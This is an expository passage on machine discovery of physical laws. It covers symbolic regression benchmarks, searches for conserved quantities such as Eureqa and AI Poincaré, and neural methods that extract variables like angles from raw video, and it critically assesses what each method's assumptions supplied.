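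### Exact recovery and good fits

In 2021 William La Cava and colleagues introduced SRBench, which compares programs under one set of rules. Its problems with known answers are 116 physics equations from Udrescu and Tegmark's collection and 14 from a textbook by the mathematician Steven Strogatz. A formula counts as correct if it differs from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor. By this standard AI Feynman scored 55.8 per cent on the physics equations. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) gives this as the best published rate before its own 74.1 per cent.

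In August 2026 Ibata and colleagues reported that their program, NestyNet-SR, had exactly recovered all 120 equations in the original collection from data without noise, in a median time of six minutes on a single processor core. NestyNet-SR takes the same approach as AI Feynman, but its network estimates derivatives far more accurately, so its tests for symmetry and separability are wrong less often.

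Noise changes the picture a great deal. The columns below give the size of the random errors relative to the typical size of the output:

| Exact recovery | No noise | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibata and colleagues | 100% | 86–92% | 74–78% | 45–52% |
| *Vitrify Exact Learning* | 74% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0% |

The ranges in the first row cover three ways of choosing the final formula. The rows are not strictly comparable, because NestyNet-SR received the units of every variable and the two tests defined success slightly differently. But they do show that a high score on perfect data is a poor predictor of how well a program will handle even slightly imperfect data.

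Programs score better when judged on accuracy alone. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) reports that as noise rises to 10 per cent, the share of physics problems that AI Feynman fits well drops from 73.2 to 9.9 per cent, while two newer programs stay above 70. But a program can fit the data well without finding the law. *MorphingNet* (2026) describes a method that fitted 97.8 per cent of the physics problems almost perfectly, but its typical formula had 59 operations and 216 constants before a later step that looks for simpler structure.

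Conversely, two short formulas can be almost impossible to tell apart. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² and x² + log x, which nearly coincide when x is large, although the extra term might matter a lot scientifically. The paper's own test keeps 1,000 formulas secret and releases only numbers computed from them, so that developers cannot tune their programs to the answers. PySR recovered 29 per cent of the formulas at its default settings, an older evolutionary program recovered 5 per cent, and three others recovered essentially none. Length was the main obstacle. On the published physics equations, PySR found nearly all those with up to three operators and almost none with more than 13.

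Results on historical measurements are weaker still. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, ran 25 programs on 12 small data sets, some historical and some generated with noise, and only one program recovered one of the established equations. This was Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and the time they take to pulsate. For Kepler's six planets, the closest result was

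P = 1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

where a is the distance. It fits the data almost perfectly, but tanh levels off, so all very distant planets would have about the same period. The test was unkind in one respect. Aldeia and colleagues had shifted and rescaled the columns before the search, which turns d·√d into a much messier target.

Some of the progress on SRBench may also reflect familiarity with the benchmark. Radwan, Kronberger and Winkler (2024) raised this concern in *A Comparison of Recent Algorithms for Symbolic Regression to Genetic Programming* and used engineering data from outside SRBench, such as measurements of batteries and friction materials. Established evolutionary programs still did better on these data than the two newer systems they tested. They wanted to include more systems, but could get very few of the published programs to run on their own data.

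### What the test problems supplied

A program that scores 100 per cent on the physics equations can recover a short formula from a table that contains exactly the right columns. Udrescu and Tegmark drew most values at random between 1 and 5, independently of one another, and computed the output from the known law. The data were therefore clean and covered the full range of input combinations, and a compact formula was guaranteed to exist. Astronomers have none of these guarantees, and they cannot move planets to obtain missing observations.

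The units helped too. Udrescu and Tegmark report that dimensional analysis alone solved about a quarter of the 100 equations, leaving only a numerical factor to find. One of these is the energy of a photon, E = ħω, where the inputs are the reduced Planck constant ħ and the angular frequency ω. Their product is the only combination of their powers that has units of energy. AI Feynman still solved 93 of the 100 equations without units, so it mostly didn't need them. Being given the right variables as columns is a bigger help. Max Planck's constant was the new idea in the theory he introduced in 1900 to explain the light given off by hot bodies, but a program that receives ħ as a column only has to find the multiplication.

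Designers can also help a search less directly, by having it test for symmetries. AI Feynman had to establish from the data that gravity depends on differences between coordinates, but its designers had programmed it to look for differences, sums, products and ratios, because physicists had learned that these often matter. Bartlett and colleagues list other knowledge that users can build into a search, such as conservation laws, the behaviour expected at extreme values, and a partial theory with a term missing. All of this knowledge narrows the search, but if it were wrong, it would exclude the correct formula.

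Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, rebuilt the data sets to remove some of this help. In the original collection, even the speed of light was a variable between 1 and 5. The law of friction, F = μN, and the force on a charge, F = qE, were the same problem, because both multiplied two numbers from the same range. The new version fixes physical constants at their real values and draws most other quantities from ranges typical of experiments, often spanning two powers of ten. Of the 120 rebuilt equations, PySR recovered 32 and AI Feynman 11.

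Matsubara and colleagues then added between one and three columns of irrelevant random numbers to each table. PySR's total fell to 8 and AI Feynman's to zero. Some of the damage did not show in accuracy scores. A program called DSR, which trains a neural network to write formulas, fitted 77 per cent of the easiest problems almost perfectly, but nearly half of these well-fitting formulas used at least one irrelevant column.

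These three programs date from 2020 to 2023, and newer ones would probably do better. The size of the drop still matters, because choosing the relevant measurements was a large part of the original discoveries. Semmelweis's records, for example, would have contained many irrelevant columns about diet, crowding and priests.

### Formulas that nobody knew

Udrescu and Tegmark ended their 2020 paper by looking forward to the first time symbolic regression would discover a useful, previously unknown physics formula. It had arguably already done so in biology with the 2017 equation for cell division, although Trepat's laboratory had chosen and measured both quantities in that equation.

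Physics now has modest examples, such as formulas that serve as emulators by approximating the output of a slow simulation. The power spectrum of the universe's large-scale structure describes how strongly matter clumps at different scales. Bartlett and colleagues report that formulas for it are far more effective than existing neural-network emulators. The variables are the simulation's settings, so whoever wrote the simulation had already chosen them. The formulas save a lot of computing time, but they summarise a theory that cosmologists already had.

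An experiment on galaxies comes closer to having the program choose a variable. Astronomers know that the acceleration of matter orbiting in a galaxy is closely related to the pull expected from its visible gas and stars. They normally add the two contributions before looking for a formula. Ibata and colleagues gave NestyNet-SR the contributions separately, as g_gas and g_disk, and its search found that a weighted sum worked best, with g_gas + g_disk/2 and g_gas + g_disk/3 as the leading candidates. A separate fit gave a weight of 0.56 ± 0.14. The weight represents the stars' mass per unit of light, which is estimated at about 0.5 from models of stars.

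A curve based on this simple sum predicted accelerations in 14 galaxies kept out of the fitting to within about 35 per cent, while a neural network that could use the two contributions in any way was typically off by a factor of more than four. The weighted sum is a derived quantity, and the program found it from its parts. But it was a rediscovery, and Ibata and colleagues had picked the two parts and expressed both as accelerations, so that adding them made sense. The data also did not determine the rest of the law, because five different formulas for the curve predicted the new galaxies about equally well.

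Symbolic regression can therefore reach a new formula without further help. It also builds derived quantities, such as the coordinate differences in the gravitation problem, although AI Feynman discards these after solving each equation. Programs that fit several experiments together, such as NestyNet-SR, can also look for a constant that differs between experiments, such as the stiffness of each spring. This is a latent variable like those BACON attached to wires and batteries. As with BACON, someone must first sort the measurements by spring.

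The search cannot introduce a variable that nobody measured or a new object. Given the positions of Uranus and the other planets known in 1845, it might return an adjusted exponent in the law of gravity, like Hall's for Mercury. With great luck it might find an extra term equal to the pull of Neptune, but a person would still have to recognise that the term described a planet.

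## Finding conserved quantities

A formula search normally predicts one column of a table from the others. Some of the most important laws of physics instead state that a certain combination of variables stays the same while the variables themselves change. Physicists call such a combination a conserved quantity.

A weight bouncing on a spring has position x and velocity v, in units where its mass and the spring's stiffness both equal 1.

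| Time | x | v | x + v | x² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.48 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | −0.84 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | −1.00 | −0.93 | 1.00 |

The weight's energy is half of x² + v². If someone pulls the weight twice as far before letting go, x² + v² stays at 4 instead of 1.

A program looking for this formula has no target column to fit. If the result only has to stay constant, the shortest answer is a number such as 7. Banning bare numbers doesn't help much, because sin²x + cos²x is always 1. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, give a more awkward example, 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²). It depends on x, but varies only between 4.5699 and 4.5700 during the swing in the table. The true energy, computed from noisy measurements, would vary more.

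The search also has too many correct answers. If x² + v² is constant, so is every function of it, including its cube and its logarithm.

### Schmidt and Lipson's pendulums

Schmidt and Lipson began developing Eureqa at Cornell University in 2006, according to Communications of the ACM. They wanted a program that could take a table with many columns and return an equation using only the few that matter. In what Quanta Magazine describes as an arms race, Eureqa evolved both the formulas and the selection of data points used to test them, favouring points that the current formulas handled badly.

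For conserved quantities, they added a requirement that a formula should predict how one variable changes relative to another. Suppose the weight is at x = 0.6 with v = 0.8. Then x is rising at a rate of 0.8, and the spring is reducing v at a rate of 0.6, so the measured ratio Δx/Δv is 0.8/(−0.6) = −1.33. If a formula f(x, v) stays constant, calculus gives another value for the same ratio:

dx/dv = −(∂f/∂v) / (∂f/∂x)

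Here ∂f/∂v is the rate at which f changes when only v changes. The two values should agree.

| Candidate f | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| x² + v² | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| x² + 2v² | −2.67 | −1.33 |
| 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) | 0 | −1.33 |
| sin²x + cos²x | undefined (0/0) | −1.33 |

The trivial candidates fail because they don't describe how x and v change together. The cube of x² + v² still passes, but a preference for short formulas rules it out.

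The sign matters too, because a program that ignores signs would accept the formula v² − x², which predicts +1.33. This formula is twice the weight's Lagrangian, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy. A Lagrangian is not constant, but physicists can derive the equation of motion from it. The Hamiltonian is the total energy written as a formula in the state variables. Schmidt and Lipson changed the signs in their score to search for different types of law.

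The researchers tested the method on four devices from undergraduate laboratories: a cart held between springs on an air track, two carts joined by springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. Cameras tracked infrared markers on the devices. They converted the marker positions into angles and smoothed the data to estimate velocities and accelerations. The search could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine.

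For the pendulum, the result depended on which columns they supplied:

| Columns supplied | Law found |
|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position | The equation of a circle |
| Angle θ and angular velocity ω | Energy, ω² − 19.6 cos θ |
| θ, ω and angular acceleration | The equation of motion |

The double pendulum was much harder, since it moves chaotically at high energy. Given only fast, chaotic motion, the program settled on conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly true when gravity matters little. Given only gentle swings, it found approximations that hold for small angles. With both kinds of data, it found the energy after 30 to 40 hours of computing. For a simulated double pendulum with equal arms and masses, the formula is

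ω₁² + ½ω₂² + ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − 19.6 cos θ₁ − 9.8 cos θ₂.

Recovering this formula without a target column is impressive. But the program returned about ten formulas of different lengths, and Schmidt and Lipson made the final choice by inspection, looking for the point on the Pareto front where accuracy suddenly jumped.

The program still found conserved quantities when some of its mathematical operators were removed. Without cosine, it used a shifted sine. Without either, it found ω² + 9.71θ² − 0.70θ⁴ for the pendulum, which closely approximates the energy at moderate angles. In another test, Schmidt and Lipson simulated 100 double pendulums with different masses and arm lengths. A second search, given these masses and lengths as variables, found how the coefficients depend on them. The only remaining constant was 19.6, twice the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared.

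### What the scoring rule assumed

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program found these laws without prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) dispute this in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, and also argue that the published score could not have worked.

Hillar and Sommer's mathematical objection concerns systems with more than two variables. To predict Δx/Δy in these systems, the published rule substitutes the measured ratio into the formula's derivatives. The result always equals the measured ratio, so every candidate formula gets a perfect score. They point out that any other formula would have given the same result in Schmidt and Lipson's own worked example for the double pendulum.

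They infer that Schmidt and Lipson actually used a rule closer to the two-variable version above. Applied to a position x, its velocity v and its acceleration a, that rule requires

v · ∂f/∂x + a · ∂f/∂v = 0.

A Hamiltonian satisfies this condition because of Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of classical mechanics. If the sign is reversed and the kinetic energy has a simple form, the condition becomes Newton's second law. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the score contained the physics the method was supposed to discover.

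This conclusion goes too far for a single cart or pendulum, because the condition only requires that f not change over time. That assumes something is conserved, but it doesn't assume anything about forces.

The objection is stronger for two carts joined by a spring. The rule requires each cart's position and velocity to balance separately. A score like this would therefore favour energy, which passes this test, over total momentum, which fails it even though it is also conserved when no outside force acts on the carts.

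Schmidt and Lipson acknowledge that the choice of columns had a similar effect. Supplying velocities biases the search towards energy laws, and adding accelerations biases it towards force laws.

### Counting before writing formulas

*AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2020) avoids trivial formulas by counting conserved quantities before looking for any formula. A system's state can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each variable, and this point traces a path as the system moves. Each independent conserved quantity removes one dimension from the surface that the path fills, so the number of conserved quantities is the dimension of the state space minus the dimension of that surface.

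The weight on a spring has two state variables, x and v. Its path is the circle x² + v² = 1, which is a curve and so has one dimension. That leaves 2 − 1 = 1 conserved quantity, the energy.

A planet moving in a plane has two position coordinates and two velocity components. Under an inverse-square force, it returns to its starting point with its starting velocity, so its path through these four dimensions is a one-dimensional closed loop. That gives 4 − 1 = 3 conserved quantities: the energy, the angular momentum, and the direction in which the long axis of the ellipse points.

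A constant such as 7 does not confine the path, so it adds nothing to the count. Energy and its cube confine the path in the same way, so they count as one quantity.

To estimate the dimension of the surface, the program takes states from the path, displaces them at random and trains a neural network to move them back. The network can undo displacements off the surface but not along it, because a point moved along the surface is still a valid state. The corrected points therefore spread out only along the surface, and the program counts the directions in which they hardly spread.

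Liu and Tegmark tested this on simulations of five systems, and the number of conserved quantities was right for all five. They then used AI Feynman to look for formulas and found 10 of 13. The three it missed were the direction of the planet's ellipse, the energy of a double pendulum at large angles, and the energy of three bodies attracting one another. Schmidt and Lipson had already found the double pendulum formula, so a method that is better at counting conserved quantities is not always better at finding their formulas.

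The program could also detect when a conservation law was only approximate. Liu and Tegmark changed the exponent in the law of gravity from 2 to 2 + ε, where ε is small. The ellipse then turns by an angle of about ε per orbit, and after roughly 1/ε orbits the path has spread over a two-dimensional surface. The number of conserved quantities therefore falls from 3 to 4 − 2 = 2. Hall proposed a change of this kind for Mercury, but with his exponent the path would need millions of orbits to spread out.

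The method assumes that the path eventually fills the whole surface it can reach. A double pendulum released with both arms at about 65 degrees repeats its motion, so the method counts 3 conserved quantities, although a double pendulum generally conserves only energy. Liu and Tegmark treat this as a useful way to find repeating orbits. But it also means the method cannot tell from a single recording whether it has found a law of the system or an effect of how the motion started.

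### Starting from the equations

In *AI Poincaré 2.0*, Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark (2022) remove that assumption by giving the program the system's differential equations instead of recorded motion. The equations specify the direction f in which each state moves. A quantity H is conserved if it does not change in that direction, that is, if ∇H · f = 0, where ∇H lists H's rates of change along each axis. For the spring, f = (v, −x) and H = x² + v² has ∇H = (2x, 2v), so ∇H · f = 2xv − 2xv = 0.

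The program trains several neural networks to satisfy this condition and penalizes them for learning similar quantities. It then counts how many of the learned quantities are independent. Separately, it tries formulas in order of length and rejects each one as soon as it fails at a test point. This search found 16 formulas, including the energy, momentum and angular momentum of three bodies. It missed longer ones, such as the fourth conserved quantity of an equation for shallow-water waves.

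Liu expected two conserved quantities for a weight that oscillates twice as fast in one direction as in the other, because such a weight does not conserve angular momentum. The program surprised him by counting three. The third was already in the literature, though few physicists know about it. Its formula was too long for the program's search to find, so the researchers worked it out themselves. The count contributed by correcting the researchers' expectations, but it did not add to physics.

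The three-body problem shows how much the definition of a conservation law matters. In a plane, it has 12 state variables. Any path is a curve, so 12 − 1 = 11 quantities stay constant along it, at least locally, and the program found 11. Physicists recognise only four as conservation laws: energy, angular momentum and two components of momentum. To get four, Liu and colleagues required each quantity to be a sum of terms for single bodies and terms that depend only on the distance between two bodies. They took this preference for sums and symmetry from a textbook by Lev Landau.

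### Sparse formulas and recent work

Another approach starts with a library of terms and looks for a weighted sum that stays constant. For the spring, the library might contain x², xv and v², and the weights would be 1, 0 and 1. Finding the weights is a standard matrix calculation, so this approach is much faster than evolving formulas. However, the answer can contain only terms from the library.

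*From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026) reports that one such search found previously unknown conservation laws in applications where people supplied the governing equations and the candidate terms. These new formulas are a stronger achievement than another rediscovery of a pendulum's energy.

In other recent work, researchers have tried to determine when a search has found every conserved quantity. *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025) describes neural deflation, a method that learns conserved quantities one at a time and requires each to be independent of those before it. When no more exist, the error on held-out data rises sharply. For a solvable system of N particles, which has N conserved quantities, the error rose at quantity N + 1. For another system, which conserves only energy, it rose at the second. The basic method needs the system's equations, but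 an extension works from recorded motion. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) notes that researchers have also developed methods for quantum systems whose dynamics are unknown.

Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, addresses the problem of trivial constants. His program compares a quantity's variation within each run to its variation between runs. The spring's x² + v² stays at 1 in one run and at 4 in another, while the number 7 is the same in every run. The test flagged an expression for the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection, that barely varied either within runs or between them.

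Ray reports that the program found a law in all four systems that have one and none in the five that do not. But one of those five, a double pendulum without friction, does conserve energy, so the program missed a law there. The choice of library also relied on known answers. The program received logarithms for a predator-prey model because that model's known conserved quantity contains them. For the spring, the program accepted a trigonometric expression instead of the energy.

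### From a constant to the concept of energy

Most of these results are derived quantities for a single system. Staying constant is not enough to show which of them deserve a name. For a weight that oscillates equally fast in both directions of a plane, with momenta pₓ and p_y, both of these are conserved:

L = x·p_y − y·pₓ and K = xy + pₓp_y.

Liu and colleagues found that their program returned K and discarded L, the angular momentum, as redundant because it happened to try addition before subtraction. There is no reason to prefer L for this one system, but physicists prefer it because, unlike K, it is also conserved for planets and anything else moving under a force directed at a fixed centre. A program that studies one system at a time cannot discover this difference.

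Schmidt and Lipson came closest to comparing systems. They counted the terms that recurred in the best formulas for their four types of device and found squared velocities, which represent kinetic energy, in all four. Starting the double-pendulum search with terms from simpler systems cut its time from 30–40 hours to 7–8. This reuse was modest, since the researchers specified that an angle in one system corresponds to a position in another, and all four systems were mechanical.

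Energy covers much more than motion. When a 0.2 kg cart moving at one metre per second comes to rest through friction, its 0.1 joules of kinetic energy become heat, enough to warm a gram of water by about 0.02°C. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much mechanical work it takes to produce a given amount of heat, and physicists could then use the same unit for a falling weight, a hot kettle and a burning lump of coal. A program given sufficiently precise temperature data might find a weighted sum of motion and temperature that stays constant, but someone would first have to suspect that temperature mattered and include it in the data.

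None of these programs has linked motion, heat and chemistry. AI-Newton, a later program that carries concepts from one experiment to the next, also found conservation laws, but only within mechanics. Liu has become more critical of this line of work. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) write that earlier "AI physicist" systems, including AI Poincaré, typically relied on assumptions that "bake in" the physics.

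In a 2009 letter quoted by Communications of the ACM, the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams raised a broader doubt. They allowed that machines might contribute to normal science but saw no mechanism by which machines could establish new physical law. This goes further than the evidence, since the sparse searches have since found previously unknown conservation laws in particular systems. The doubt applies better to the general concept of energy, which physicists kept even when their measurements seemed to contradict it. In some radioactive decays, the electron carries away less energy than the nucleus loses, and the missing amount varies. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle carried the rest, and experimenters detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956. A program that accepts only constant combinations of its given variables would have reported no law.

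## Finding variables in raw measurements

Before Schmidt and Lipson's program could search for the energy of a pendulum, people had to turn camera recordings into angles. A colour video frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, none of which is an angle. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained neural networks to find a few useful variables in raw measurements like these.

### Squeezing data through a few numbers

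The usual tool is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns each measurement into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder has to rebuild the measurement from that list alone. Suppose every picture shows the same pendulum held at a different angle. One number is enough to tell the pictures apart, and the decoder can learn the rest because it never changes. If the list contains only one number, training pushes the encoder to use it for the angle or something equivalent.

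Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, adapted this design in a program called SciNet. Its decoder also receives a question, which it answers instead of rebuilding the input. In one test, the encoder received 50 positions of a simulated damped oscillator, and the question was where the oscillator would be at some other time. The researchers varied the spring's stiffness and the strength of the damping, and allowed SciNet three latent numbers. After training, one number changed almost linearly with the damping, another followed the stiffness, and the third hardly changed. The typical error was below 2 per cent of the amplitude.

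Stiffness and damping ended up in separate latent numbers partly because the training penalised statistical dependence between those numbers and the researchers had varied the two properties independently. In many real data sets the important properties vary together, and Iten and colleagues say such cases will need further criteria.

The number of latent variables can be informative even when nobody knows what they mean. The researchers also gave SciNet the outcome probabilities of measurements on qubits, the basic units of quantum information. Its errors dropped as they allowed more latent variables, up to two for a single qubit and six for a pair, the same figures that quantum theory gives. Iten and colleagues proved that if the decoder is smooth, an encoder needs at least as many variables as the data have independent ways of varying. Without that condition, one number would always be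 enough, because you can pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324.

### Sun-centred angles from Earth-based observations

For its best-known result, SciNet was given the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth on a single date, and had to predict both directions week by week for up to 50 weeks. Its designers allowed it two latent numbers, which it could update only by adding a fixed constant to each number every week. The data came from a simulation in which Earth and Mars move around the Sun in circles at constant speed.

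The table shows what such a simulation gives, starting when the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars.

| Week | Sun from Earth | Mars from Earth | Earth from Sun | Mars from Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 214° | −8° | 34° | 18° |
| 10 | 249° | −2° | 69° | 37° |
| 15 | 283° | 14° | 103° | 55° |
| 20 | 318° | 34° | 138° | 73° |

Mars appears to move backwards and then forwards when seen from the Earth, so adding a constant to its angle each week cannot reproduce its motion. Its angle as seen from the Sun, however, increases by about 3.7° every week. The encoder can compute Mars's Sun-centred angle because the Earth is inside Mars's orbit, so a line from the Earth in any direction crosses that orbit exactly once. After training, SciNet's two numbers were linear combinations of the Sun-centred angles of the Earth and Mars, and its predictions were typically within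 1.5° of the true directions.

One of the two Sun-centred angles was already in the input, because the direction of the Earth from the Sun is the direction of the Sun from the Earth plus half a turn, as the table shows. The other angle was new, but the rule of adding a constant had excluded almost every alternative.

Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, removed that rule and had the network learn how its latent numbers change. They also used the data to choose how many numbers to use. The error fell sharply between one number and two, and only slightly after that. The two numbers were again linear combinations of the Sun-centred angles and again changed at constant rates. This is better evidence than the original result because the network learned the steady motion in training, although the orbits were still simulated circles.

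Iten and colleagues compare SciNet's result to Copernicus's conclusion that the Sun is at the centre of the solar system. I think two angles are too little to support that comparison. The arrow from the Earth to Mars is the sum, in either order, of an arrow from the Earth to the Sun and an arrow from the Sun to Mars. If the Earth-to-Sun arrow comes first, Mars circles the Sun, and if it comes second, Mars moves on a circle whose centre travels around the Earth, as in a simple version of Ptolemy's system. Both pictures make the same predictions from the same two angles. SciNet found the variables that make the motion simple, but a new framework would also have to specify which body moves around which.

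### Counting the variables in a video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, started from video. Their group at Columbia University included Lipson. The method has three steps:

1. An autoencoder learns to predict upcoming frames, passing the information through a list of 64 or 8,192 numbers. Each moment of the video becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions.
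2. A standard algorithm estimates how many dimensions the points really fill. It relies on how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a surface.
3. A second autoencoder squeezes the list down to the estimated number of variables.

The preprint *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* compares the estimated number of state variables with the known number for six systems. A double pendulum has four: an angle and an angular velocity for each arm.

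| System | Video | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle moving along a circular path | Simulated | 2.19 | 2 |
| Spiral wave in a chemical reaction | Simulated | 2.16 | 2 |
| Pendulum | Simulated | 2.05 | 2 |
| Double pendulum | Real | 4.71 | 4 |
| Swing stick (two pivoting rods) | Real | 4.89 | 4 |
| Double pendulum with a springy arm | Simulated | 5.34 | 6 |

These estimates are impressively close for something computed from pixels, but rounding them to the nearest whole number would give the wrong answer, 5, for each of the last three systems. Chen and colleagues still used the correct number of variables, such as six for the springy pendulum, so they must have relied on something besides the estimates. They also tried four other estimation algorithms, two of which gave more than 5 for the circle. Without the known answers, it would have been harder to tell which algorithm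 to trust.

The variables were harder to interpret than their number. Columbia Engineering (2022) reports that two of the double pendulum's four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. When they restarted the program, it returned the same number of variables, but the variables were different.

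### Why the count does not settle the variables

This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the data determine one set of variables or allow many equivalent ones. If an angle θ describes a pendulum's position, so does θ³, because the decoder can recover θ by taking the cube root. Any other invertible function of θ works too. With two variables, the encoder can also mix them, which allows even more equivalent sets.

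The equations of motion give a reason to prefer some choices. For small swings, in suitable units, the angle θ and the angular velocity ω obey

dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −θ.

If u = θ³ replaces the angle, the same motion becomes

du/dt = 3u^(2/3)·ω and dω/dt = −u^(1/3).

The predictions are identical, but a physicist would choose the first pair. Simplicity does not always decide, however. For small swings, the mixtures p = θ + ω and q = θ − ω obey dp/dt = −q and dq/dt = p, which are just as simple as the original equations. For larger swings, the original variables are simpler, because the second equation becomes dω/dt = −sin θ, and using p and q would put the sine in both equations instead of one.

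So a method can count the variables correctly and predict well without finding the textbook ones. Lipson suggested that getting different variables on each run points to alternative ways of describing the universe. It may, but a network that starts from random settings would also do this if it were only re-encoding the familiar variables.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

One remedy is to build the preference for simple equations into the training. In *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019) combined an autoencoder with a library of candidate terms, such as z, z² and sin z, where z is a latent variable. Training penalises the network for reconstructing the data badly, for choosing latent variables whose motion the library cannot describe, and for using many terms. The last penalty favours sparse equations, in which most of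 the library's terms have a weight of zero.

This would count against θ³, whose equation needs fractional powers. It also depends on the right terms being in the library. On simulated pendulum video, Champion and colleagues specified in advance that there was one variable and that the equation should give its acceleration. Five of ten training runs then found the correct equation. A later version, in *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022), found the equation from 14 seconds of real video and estimated gravitational acceleration at 9.876 metres per second squared, within 1 per cent of the accepted value. A pendulum's swing depends only on the ratio of gravity to its length, so calculating that figure also requires the length in metres, which can't be obtained from the pixels.

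*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) makes a weaker assumption. It extends the Columbia method by requiring the variables to change smoothly over time, which makes them easier to use in calculations. But many re-encodings of an angle are also smooth, so this requirement doesn't single out the angle itself.

Interventions offer a different kind of information. If an experimenter changes only one property, only one variable should change in a good set, while several would usually change in a mixed set. Theorists have proved that this can identify the underlying variables under certain conditions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested the idea on a real device in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*. In the device, a lamp shines through two rotating polarising filters at a camera. The methods being tested had to recover five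 inputs (the lamp's red, green and blue brightness settings and the angles of the two filters) from the device's images and sensor readings.

The method that used interventions received 60,000 images. Its variables had an average correlation of 0.891 with the true inputs when the images came from a simulator without noise, but only 0.285 when they came from the camera. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from the lamp and sensors. The real images still contained the information, since an ordinary network trained with the right answers could recover all five inputs. Another method, which combined several kinds of sensor, failed to separate the two filter angles even though one sensor measured one of them almost perfectly. None of the tested methods recovered the inputs consistently.

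This test is more informative than most in the field, because researchers usually generate data that satisfy their own method's assumptions. But the set-up made the task easier, since there were five known inputs and the experimenters could set them at will.

### Formulas from a network's internal messages

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the choice through the structure of the network. It used a graph network, which treats a system as a set of connected objects. For each pair of particles, one small network computes a "message", a list of up to 100 numbers. The program adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second network uses the total to predict that particle's acceleration.

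This resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces on a body add up and determine its acceleration. The researchers trained the network on accelerations alone, without giving it the forces, and used a penalty that pushed most of the numbers in each message to zero. For particles attracting each other by an inverse-square law in two dimensions, the remaining numbers were almost exactly linear combinations of the true force components, with an R² of 0.990 (1 would be a perfect match). Without the penalty, R² was 0.004. The penalty failed for electric charges, where R² was also 0.004, but limiting each message to two numbers instead gave 0.947.

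The addition step explains why the messages matched the forces so closely. Suppose each message were the cube of a force. Forces of 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their cubes add up to 28. A single force of about 3.04 also has a cube of 28, so the second network would receive the same input in both cases even though the total forces differ. Linear combinations avoid this problem because adding them gives the same linear combination of the total force. The network therefore identified force largely because its designers had assumed that influences act between pairs of objects and add up.

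The researchers then ran Eureqa on the messages to get formulas. For the inverse-square law in three dimensions, one message component was

(0.021·Δx − 0.077·Δy)·m₂ / r³,

where Δx and Δy are the separations along two axes, m₂ is a mass and r is the distance. Because the separations grow in proportion to r, dividing by r³ gives an inverse-square law. The search had some help, since its inputs included r and the separations as well as the raw positions. Working on one part of the network at a time also makes the search much smaller. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching them separately means trying two billion, while searching them together means a billion billion. Later work used a graph network to recover gravity from planetary data.

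The same method produced a formula that nobody had known. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is. Cranmer and colleagues took 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe and trained a network on their masses, positions and velocities. Only one number in each message carried information, and the extracted formula for the excess density δ was

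δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), where e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇).

Here M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ is the mass of a neighbour at distance rⱼ, and the Cs are fitted constants. The quantity e is a sum over the neighbours that gives more weight to heavy and close ones. The new formula had an average error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that counted all the mass within a fixed distance equally.

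The new formula has seven adjustable constants and the older one has three, so some improvement in fit was expected. A second test is more convincing. The researchers hid the densest 20 per cent of the halos and repeated the whole process, which produced a formula of the same form. On the hidden halos, this formula was more accurate than the network it came from. Its error was 0.0892, only slightly worse than in training, while the network's was 0.142, more than twice its training error.

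### Pixel2Phys and language-model agents

Recent systems use language models to direct the process. *Pixel2Phys* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images. One extracts variables from a video, a second looks for equations and a third tests them. The fourth reads the reports and decides whether to revise the variables or the equations. This addresses a circular problem, since good variables and good equations are each hard to find without the other.

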